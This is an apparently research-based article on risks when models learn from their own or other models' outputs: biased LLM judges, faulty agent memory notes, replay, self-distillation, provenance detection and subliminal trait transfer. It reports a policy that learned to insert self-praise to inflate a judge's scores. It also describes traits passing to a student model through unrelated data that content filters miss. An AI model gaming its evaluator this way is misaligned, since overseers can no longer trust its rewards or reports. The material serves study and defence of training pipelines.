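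2ε / (z − ε),

on a scale from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.05 and half of the outputs acceptable, the bound is 0.22. If only a tenth are acceptable, it is 2, which guarantees nothing. The same judge is therefore much riskier on hard tasks, where few outputs deserve to pass.

### Making the judge more independent

The simplest change is to use **a judge from another model family**. This removes the judge's preference for its own text, but the two families may have trained on much the same web pages and learned the same mistakes. A **panel** reduces the errors that its members don't share. If each of k judges has error variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the variance of their average is

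v × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

If the correlation c between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance by a third, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Most of the evidence for panels comes from using them as the reference standard for measurement, not from training policies against them.

Hiding authorship helps if it also disguises the style, as the rewriting experiment suggests, but rewriting every answer takes extra work and may change its quality. Judging one criterion at a time takes less work. Yang, Hu and colleagues had biased judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer by itself. Because about two-thirds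 of the bias remained, the method is better used alongside an independent judge than in place of one.

**Activation edits** change the judge's internal state while it reads. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that separated biased verdicts from unbiased ones, then added it as the model judged news summaries. They used three models from other families to decide which verdicts were justified.

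| Method | Unjustified self-votes reversed | Justified self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the other model reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-balanced activation edit | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO on labelled verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

The edit corrected 97% of the unjustified votes, but it also reversed about half of the correct ones, so it made the judge less reliable as well as less biased. DPO corrected fewer unjustified votes but reversed far fewer correct ones. The reminder reversed nearly all the correct votes and none of the unjustified ones.

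**Consistency training** rewards a judge for agreeing with itself. In *ConsistRM*, the judge compares the same two answers eight times. Its label for training is the sign of

average of the current verdicts + average of its past labels,

with +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The judge earns a further small reward if its critique resembles the other critiques. Without any human labels, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five tests of judgement from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on labelled data. It also made verdicts depend less on the order of the answers.

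These are good results for a judge, but they don't test a policy trained against that judge. The method also makes early mistakes hard to undo. If all the past labels favour the wrong answer, their average is −1, and even eight correct verdicts can only bring the sum to zero, which gives no label. Errors the judge makes consistently also remain, as they do with majority votes.

**A fixed judge** does not pick up preferences that the policy acquires during training. But it keeps its original biases, and the policy can learn to exploit them over long training, as happened with the verifier that drew a model past the truth to the verifier's own estimate. A judge that is a frozen copy of the policy also starts with the policy's preferences. The self-review gates in Song and colleagues' experiment changed every round, and a run with a frozen gate would have helped separate the effect of a drifting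 judge from that of a poor one.

Basing part of the reward on rules gives training a signal that persuasive wording cannot change. The Qwen Team trained a policy to predict what a terminal would return, but it learned to add self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's ratings without making the prediction more accurate. In response, the team combined the judge's ratings with a program's pass-or-fail verdict in a ratio of 9 to 1, on the examples where such a program was available.

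The program's check supplies only a tenth of the reward, which is not much protection by itself. The check and the judge's ratings each go up to 25 points, so if the ratio applies to each example, a policy that fails the check loses 2.5 points. Praise that raised all five ratings by one would add 4.5 points, more than the policy lost. The team's other two measures therefore matter. The judge's instructions for *Qwen-AgentWorld* require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, so praise inserted there adds nothing to the reward. The program also removes the policy's reasoning, where it might have praised its own work, and passes only the marked prediction to the judge.

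## Memories an agent writes from its own experience

A judge's score usually affects a model once, in the training step that uses it. But an agent that writes a judgement into a memory file can reread it before every similar task, so an early mistake has many more chances to do harm, even if the model's weights never change.

### From episode to note and back

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat an egg. The program saves the sequence of the agent's actions and the simulation's responses as an *episode*, along with whether the agent succeeded. Later the model reads several episodes and writes a general note, such as "pick an object up before heating it". Before the next heating task, the program retrieves this note and adds it to the model's input. The model acts on the note, and later uses the new episode to write more notes.

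*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memories into three stages. *Storage* keeps episodes almost as they happened, *reflection* corrects or criticises single episodes, and *experience* draws general rules from many of them. Each stage adds more of the model's own judgement, from stored episodes, whose observations come from the environment, to general rules, which the model infers entirely by itself.

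An agent can keep its experience as text or train it into its weights. A developer can read and delete a text note, but usually has no simple way to find or remove a lesson that training has spread across billions of weights.

### Good experience, bad notes

An agent can write faulty notes even from correct experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, showed this with ARC-AGI problems, puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote notes from the correct solutions to those problems and tried the problems again with the notes in its input.

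The researchers compared two ways of writing the notes. In one, the model consolidated the whole pool of solutions in a single update. In the other, called streaming, it updated its notes after each problem and went through the pool repeatedly. With the single-update notes, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 problems after 50 refresh rounds. With the streamed notes, it solved only 10 by the tenth round, fewer than it would have solved without notes.

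This design points to consolidation as the cause of the fall because both versions used the same model, problems and solutions. The solutions were correct, so bad experience cannot explain the fall. Input length cannot explain it either, since padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

In another control, the researchers gave the model the raw episodes instead of notes. They compared this with several restricted forms of note-taking on a larger stream of ARC-AGI problems.

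| What happens to each new episode | GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites its existing notes | 43.2% |
| It adds notes and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| It adds notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The program keeps the raw episode | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. This suggests that seeing old notes did more harm than rewriting, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. A model that has just read a mistaken rule probably interprets the next episode to fit it, much as an agent can mistake its own past actions for evidence. The remaining 6.6-point gap between the best notes and the raw episodes is the loss from summarising each episode once.

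The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on 33 problems that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. With notes from the first pass, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 problems in all ten runs. The runs without memory solved all 33 at least once, but apparently because the problems were chosen that way, so the figure of 11 somewhat exaggerates the harm. This selection does not affect the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

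Some of the faulty notes merged lessons from different kinds of task, and others left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

Stronger models have the same problem. The researchers let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory and reached 80% with it, but had fallen to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it started. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the falls from the peak look larger than they were. But GPT-5.5 also finished ten points below its score without memory.

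Raw episodes did not always work better than notes. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 74% of tasks with one kind of note and on at most 70% with raw episodes. But in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 58% to 85% with notes, depending on which of four kinds it used, and 90% with all the raw episodes.

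### Errors that outlive the note

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. The simpler way is that the agent retrieves the faulty note and uses it again. The other, called *error reproduction*, happens when the note shapes what the agent does and the model later writes the error into a new note based on the resulting episode.

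Suppose the kitchen agent follows a note to look for the microwave in the cabinets. It opens three cabinets, finds the microwave on the counter and heats the egg, so the episode counts as a success. If the developer then deletes the note, the episode remains, and a model that summarises it may infer that successful agents search the cabinets first. Checking the outcome would not catch this mistake, because the agent did heat the egg.

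The remedy they tested, *Anti-Persistence*, stores episodes and outcomes but no general notes. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar episodes and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, and the program deletes the guidance after the task.

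The experiment covered three models and three simulated environments: ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which has tasks in elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

| Memory | Average success over nine combinations of model and environment |
|---|---|
| None (a standard agent called ReAct) | 40.6% |
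| General notes only | 49.0% |
| Notes and episodes together | 49.3% |
| Episodes only | 53.5% |
| Episodes with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, despite the paper's title. But agents did worse with both episodes and notes than with episodes alone. Writing fresh guidance didn't increase the number of model calls, which was about 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for episodes only.

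Anti-Persistence adds both the guidance and the selector, so its lead over plain episodes does not isolate the effect of deleting the guidance. A closer test varied only whether the agent stored its guidance for later tasks or deleted it. Deleting it raised Llama-4-Scout's success by 28.0 points in ALFWorld and 12.3 in WebShop, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 3.3 and 6.7 points.

These results show that stored notes did harm, but not how much of the harm came from error reproduction. To look for it, Wang and colleagues flagged notes that were associated with lower success when retrieved, then traced the later notes that came from episodes using them. In most of the six settings they checked, these descendants were more likely to be flagged too, in one case by 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain notes mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the notes and their descendants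 look bad. So error reproduction is plausible, but this audit does not establish it.

Deleting every note also removes the correct ones. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without notes, 40% with correct notes and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. In this small test, correct notes helped far more than wrong ones hurt, so a reliable way to tell them apart would be valuable.

### When agents copy the record

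Raw episodes worked well for Zhang's team partly because the main tests used correct solutions, but real agents also record their failures. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrieve similar past tasks, along with their own answers, and use them as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new answer resembled the stored answer, an effect the researchers call *experience-following*. This helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent also tends to copy wrong answers and may then store the copies as further examples.

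The researchers tested three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent began with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add to the set.

| What enters the memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
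| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that pass a comparison with the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every answer was worse than storing nothing new, while storing only verified answers worked best of the ways to add them. The last row adds a deletion rule. Once the agent has retrieved a record several times, the program deletes it if the resulting answers were poor on average. Deletion helps even though every new record has already passed a check, because a correct answer can be a misleading example for a task that only looks similar.

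The deletion rule needs a good evaluator. When a language model decided which records to add and which to delete, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model misjudged some answers and deleted useful records. Their strict evaluator had access to the correct answers, which a deployed agent usually lacks. The bottom two rows therefore show what good checking could achieve, and developers may not match those results in practice.

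### Replaying old outputs to keep old skills

Training a model's weights on experience from a new task can abruptly damage its older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers can counter this by mixing in old training data, unless privacy rules or storage limits have forced them to delete it. In that case, they can use the model's own outputs as a substitute, a method called *generative replay*.

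*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) introduced the idea for image-recognition networks. A generator produces imitations of the old images, the old network labels them, and the next network learns from these together with the new task, as described in *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017). The weak point was that good generators were hard to train step by step or on complex data, according to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). A language model is already a generator, which removes much of this difficulty.

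Replay works because it holds the model near its old behaviour. Let p₀ be the old model and p the one in training. Over outputs y drawn from p₀, the average training loss is

average of −log p(y) = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where H(p₀), the entropy of the old model's outputs, does not change during training. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence between the two models, so replay acts as a KL penalty, though with the models in the opposite order from the usual one in reinforcement learning. Replay gives no push on average while the two models agree, and it pulls the model back once the new task starts to change its old habits.

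*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) derives this equivalence and reports that self-generated replay eliminated forgetting in a small test, without stored data. But a model can only replay what it can still produce, as *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) points out, so replay does little to protect knowledge that rarely appears in the model's outputs.

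Replay preserves a model's mistakes as accurately as its correct answers. Suppose the old model answers 47 + 38 correctly a quarter of the time, and new outside data always gives 85. If half of the training examples for this sum are replays and the new model fits the mixture exactly, it will be right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If every later round replays the same frozen model, accuracy stays at 62.5%. If each round instead replays the latest model, accuracy rises to 81% in the next round and 91% in the one after.

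Replaying outputs from a frozen model protects against drift but keeps reintroducing old errors, while replaying outputs from an updated model allows both corrections and drift. Where new outside evidence contradicts a replayed answer, the developer can drop that answer. Replay is most useful for skills that the old model had mastered and the new data doesn't cover.

### Models that write their own lessons

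A model can also generate text to help it learn something new. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and writes implications of it. SEAL fine-tunes the model on these implications, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL rewards the implications that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful training text.

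The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications it had written itself to the training data raised this to 39.7%, and learning to write better ones raised it to 47.0%. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. A rule that discounted self-generated text in favour of the original passage would have lost nearly all of this gain. The facts came from the passage, and the model put them in a form it could learn from.

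The questions and their reference answers are SEAL's outside check, and SEAL needs them for every passage used in its reward training. They test the lesson as a whole, so a false implication could remain among useful ones. The model also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as the researchers updated it on new ones.

A model appears to forget less with on-policy self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this method, a copy of the model with extra information teaches the model without it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration for each question. The student wrote its own answer, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every step. A model trained this way on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another, kept its earlier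 skills, whereas ordinary SFT on the demonstrations damaged them.

One reason may be that the teacher stays closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 from it, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. Using the student's own answers also matters, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SFT on a teacher copy's finished answers caused more forgetting than correcting the student's own.

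The student can also pick up habits that only make sense for the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the student sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although it had been given no text. They suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in training, which works for a habit that always appears in the same place.

A student model can also learn to check its work too little, which is harder to notice and can do more damage. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five models that reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher copy full solutions to mathematics problems. All five models' scores on competition problems fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. A teacher that already has the solution seldom needs to stop and reconsider, so it assigned lower probabilities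 to words such as "wait". The students learned to check their work less, though they still needed to.

Comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B support this explanation. The model's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. When copies of the model served as teachers, showing them only final answers did less harm than showing them full solutions. Shenfeld's team used demonstrations without worked reasoning, which may be why they improved a reasoning model from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions.

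Keeping only correct answers does not always prevent such side effects. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in several tokens at a time. Over four rounds of training on their own answers to mathematics problems, both began to place the end-of-answer token much too early, with more text after it. One did so even when the researchers kept only correct answers.

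A model can also learn several skills in sequence without self-distillation. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model's average score on ten tests rose from 61.6% to 69.9%, and its mathematics scores kept improving after the mathematics training ended.

### Rules for what to keep

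For memories kept as text, the best-supported rule is to keep the raw episodes. Zhang's and Wang's teams both found that agents usually did better with episodes than with notes alone. The evidence for keeping notes as well is weaker. In Wang's experiment, agents did worse on average with both than with episodes alone. When Zhang's team let agents choose, they kept mostly raw episodes and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise everything, but agents that could not summarise at all did just as well. Raw records keep growing, though, so an agent that runs for years will probably need some form of summary.

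**Rebuilding notes from the raw record** stops one summary from becoming the source for the next. Anti-Persistence, which has been tested, rebuilds guidance for every task. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that takes less compute, as part of a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). The agent works from editable notes, and every N updates the program corrects them against a log that nobody can change. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the error after T updates could reach Tε without correction, but only about Nε with it. For N = 10 and T = 1,000, that is 10ε against 1,000ε. The bound assumes that each correction removes nearly all of the accumulated error. The paper leaves tests of the bound and its other predictions to future experiments.

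**Admitting only confirmed outcomes** has good support from Xiong's experiment, provided the check is reliable. A failure can be a confirmed outcome too. Anti-Persistence uses failed episodes to write warnings, which is safe as long as they are recorded as failures. Checks by another model have given mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted new notes in WebShop, the success rate of an agent that relied on notes rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding vetted notes to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. SSGM would instead reject any new memory that contradicts a set of protected core facts. That could block a true update, such as a user's new address, and would preserve a core fact that was wrong from the start.

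The argument that an agent's own statements are not evidence about the world is a reason to **tag inferences separately from observations**. An episode may contain both the simulation's message that the egg is hot and the agent's remark that it must be hot by now, and a later summary can easily treat them alike. SSGM calls for a verified source for each memory, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of such tags. Several of the tested systems store notes and episodes separately, but this labels only whole records, so the agent's remarks remain mixed with the observations.

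**Letting notes expire** can mean deleting either what is old or what the agent no longer uses. Xiong's team tested the second kind by deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. This shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so it saves space but does little to remove errors. SSGM, which has not been tested, gives each memory a relevance of

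exp(−(Δ/η)^κ),

where Δ is the time since its last successful retrieval, η sets how long memories last and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, relevance falls to 37% after a month and 14% after two. But each successful retrieval resets the clock, so a false note that the agent consults every day would never expire.

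## Knowing which data came from the agent

A program that manages an agent's memory can record the author of each note when it saves the note, but a developer who gathers training data from the web usually has to work out later where it came from, when much of the evidence is gone.

### Records made at the time of writing

The most reliable record of which data came from the agent is a log. For each training example that a developer's own model generates, the program can store the model's version, the prompt, and the name of any model that later scored or edited the example. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, uses *provenance* for the origin of data and *lineage* for later changes to it. A developer needs both, because if a model shortens a human-written report, the origin is human but the lineage includes a model.

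A log covers only data that stays within the developer's systems. If a user pastes an answer into a blog and a crawler collects the page a year later, nothing connects the page to the log. The developer could search the web for exact copies of its outputs, but would miss any that had been lightly edited. Shared datasets are also hard to trace. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which reconstructs how post-training datasets descend from one another, found information about their origins scattered across papers, project pages and blogs, seldom in a standard format.

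*Signed metadata* is a statement attached to a file, naming the model that generated it. The generating program signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone can then check that nobody has changed the file or the statement. The signature is very hard to fake but easy to lose, since copying the text or taking a screenshot leaves it behind. A missing signature therefore gives almost no evidence about where the data came from.

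A *statistical watermark* puts the record into the content. One common design uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into halves, differently at each position, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Suppose 60% of the model's words come from the favoured halves, against 50% by chance. In a 200-word answer, that is 120 words instead of 100, which human text would reach about once in 430 times. If someone rewrites half of the words, the expected count falls to 110, which human text reaches about 8% of the time. Mixing the answer with human writing also dilutes the mark, and translation replaces every word.

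A watermark can identify the outputs of one developer's models, as a discount on self-generated data requires. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) designed a watermark for an image generator so that developers could keep its outputs out of later training. The watermark also carries over into other models trained on the marked images, so a match can mean that an image came from the generator or from a model trained on the generator's images.

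### Detectors applied afterwards

When no record survives, a developer can run a detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of model-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on 5.1 million web pages and measured their errors. They set the main one, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. But it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. These false positives clustered within websites, so page templates probably caused many of them.

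The detector caught 72% of fully generated English texts in one benchmark, but only 36% of non-English ones. Pangram 4, a commercial version, caught 71% of the same non-English texts and flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. On essays that people had written with a language model, the open Pangram flagged 94%, while the second detector, Binoculars, flagged 34%. Stowe and Patil compared 15 detection models in *Spotlights and Blindspots* and found that none was best in every area.

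Even an error-prone detector can give a good estimate for a whole corpus. If it catches a share s of generated pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

generated share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

With s = 72% and f = 4.5%, a corpus in which 26.8% of pages are flagged is about 33% generated. Using a more elaborate version of this correction, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The English figure is over three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found in July, partly because Visokay and colleagues count edited pages and correct for text that detectors miss.

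None of these detectors can show whether a developer's own model wrote a page. The developer needs a log, a signature or a watermark to determine that.

### How errors change the weight

Take 1,000 English pages, 330 of them generated, and suppose the developer gives every flagged page a weight of 0.1. With the open Pangram's error rates, the average weights are

generated page: 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 1 = 0.352

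human page: 0.045 × 0.1 + 0.955 × 1 = 0.960.

On average, a generated page therefore counts for 0.37 of a human one, nearly four times the intended 0.1. Generated pages carry 15% of the total weight, compared with 5% if every label were right. Even deleting all the flagged pages would leave the average generated page with 0.28/0.955, or 0.29, of the weight of a human one, because the detector misses so many generated pages.

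On pages in two languages, false positives are the bigger problem. If 200 of 1,000 such pages are generated and the detector catches the same 72%, it flags 144 generated pages and 228 of the 800 human ones. The human pages lose about a quarter of their weight because of these false positives.

Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, worked out how much such labels are worth to a developer who keeps all the data. If a share α of n new examples comes from outside, unlabelled examples are worth about nα² outside ones, and perfectly labelled examples are worth nα. An imperfect label multiplies the unlabelled value by

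g²/L + (1 − g)²/(1 − L),

where g is the share of outside examples that the label correctly identifies as outside, and L is the share of all examples that it places in that group. For a million examples, 1% of them from outside, this gives:

| Labels | Approximate worth in outside examples |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 28% of generated and 4.5% of outside examples mislabelled | 320 |
| 5% of each mislabelled | 1,530 |
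| 1% of each mislabelled | 4,950 |
| Perfect | 10,000 |

A 5% error rate lets through 49,500 of 990,000 generated examples, more than five times the 9,500 outside examples beside them. A watermark therefore has to miss fewer generated examples as outside data gets rarer. When half of the examples come from outside, even perfect labels only double their value. The theory applies to estimating the frequencies of a fixed list of outcomes and holds up to constant factors, so the ratios between the rows are more informative than the numbers themselves.

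### Training with a detector's scores

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) kept flagged texts in the training data and used a detector's score to decide how often training should draw each text. If q is the detector's probability that a model wrote a text, the chance of drawing it is proportional to (1 − q)^b, with b at least 1. At b = 2, training draws a text with q = 0.2 about 16 times as often as one with q = 0.8.

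One study fine-tuned the small models GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on Wikipedia articles. In each of nine further rounds, it trained the original model again on equal amounts of human text and text from the previous round's model. The study's detector scored a random generated text above a random human one 98.6% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 94.3% of the time on unfamiliar kinds.

Compared with training on everything, resampling lowered GPT-2's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, by 26% when the model sampled freely and by 4% when it chose only among the 50 most likely tokens. For SmolLM2, the reductions were 1.5% and 2.5%, respectively.

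Resampling even beat a perfect filter that kept only the human text. Drayson and colleagues see this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. But their program drew 1.5 times as many texts as the whole pool contained, or three times the number of human texts. The resampled models therefore seem to have trained for longer than those with the perfect filter, which may explain some of their advantage. Detection also became easier as the unprotected models' writing got worse, so a detector may be less useful to a developer whose model still writes well.

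Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, try to measure contamination in a whole corpus before training. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The contamination score is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x holds the three measurements, μ their averages in clean text and Σ their covariances there. A deviation counts for more if clean text rarely varies in that direction.

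In a small test, the score correlated at 0.93 with the true share of contamination, but vocabulary alone correlated at 0.97. The contamination consisted of repetitive hand-written templates, which are easy to spot by vocabulary. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample reduced this to 4%.

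Myakala and colleagues also found that pruning suspicious text did not help a model learn facts, because the contamination had not harmed learning. When they pruned 75% of a corpus that was 70% contaminated, the filter deleted some of the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one run and from 88% to 63% in another. They have not yet tested the score on text from models trained over several rounds, so whether it helps against collapse is unknown.

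### Text with a mixed origin

In the co-written essays above, a model had typically produced 77% of the tokens, so neither "human" nor "generated" describes them well. Zhu et al. (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data Without Model Collapse?*, create mixed text by using a model to replace some of the tokens in human documents. They prove that the error stays bounded under this procedure and report that it produced better models in pretraining and fine-tuning. Giving zero weight to any text containing model output would discard this data.

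A model can also select human-written text without changing it, and researchers could detect this only from a log of what selected the text. Resampling by detector score is an example of such selection, since it may favour human writing that looks least like a model's.

Text by another company's model isn't fully independent either. According to *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026), GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models have all trained on parts of Common Crawl, so they may share some mistakes. Some models also learn directly from others. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Orca, which trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. If OpenAI trained a model on Orca's outputs, it would be training partly on text derived from its own models.

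### Models that train on one another

One model's outputs can contain information that another model lacks. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on the same books. The copies then trained for 15 rounds on varying mixtures of the original data and both copies' outputs. The table shows results for the science model. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better, and similarity measures how alike the two copies' answers to science questions are.

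| Generated share of each round's data | Loss on science | Loss on mathematics | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 0.73 → 0.88 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.73 → 0.86 |

When half of the data was generated, the science copy got much better at mathematics and almost no worse at science. The mathematics copy had trained on problems that the science copy had not, and its outputs passed on some of that knowledge. When all of the data was generated, the mathematics copy got much worse at mathematics, with its loss rising from 1.2 to 1.9.

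Along with the gain, the two copies' answers became more alike. This makes each copy less useful as a source for the other in later rounds and as an independent judge.

A model's outputs can also come back to it through another model. Wu and colleagues describe a student model that learns from a teacher and publishes text on the web, which the teacher's next version then trains on.

Wei and colleagues analyse when such loops are stable. Suppose two models each train on their own outside data and on the other's outputs. Let g₁ and g₂ be upper limits on how much a small change in one model's outputs grows as the other learns from them. The pair is certain to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

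√(g₁ × g₂) < 1.

With g₁ = 1.5 and g₂ = 0.5, the left side is 0.87, so one model can amplify changes as long as the other damps them enough. The paper also shows that exchanging outputs shrinks the differences between models with different outside data. Its experiments used simple two-dimensional data and small images, not language.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that never mentions it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

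Cloud and colleagues explain this by a shared starting point. Let the student start with weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is the change that gave it the trait. If d is small, their outputs on any input differ by about J d, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ J d. The overlap between that step and d is

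dᵀ Jᵀ J d = |J d|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the guarantee disappears.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how closely the student and teacher models have to match. Using small Pythia models, they measured how much higher the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal was than a control student's.

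| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can happen without one. Most other tests across model families found no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, a Qwen student picked up none of an OLMo teacher's three animal preferences.

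Filters that look at content can miss this kind of transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model given a preference for dolphins paraphrased ordinary text. Training a student model on faithful paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The increase was 18 points even when the text contradicted the preference. A word filter like the one OpenAI used to remove mentions of goblins would remove nothing from a list of numbers. A lineage record would show which model wrote the list, and the developer could then test that model for unwanted traits.

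The record also has to cover feedback. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences passed to the student even when the student wrote all of the training text and the teacher only supplied next-token probabilities. A log of who wrote the text would list only the student and omit the teacher's influence.

Restarting each round from a fixed model does not remove the risk. The earlier model that wrote the data may have come from the same fixed model, and transfer is strongest between models that share a starting point.

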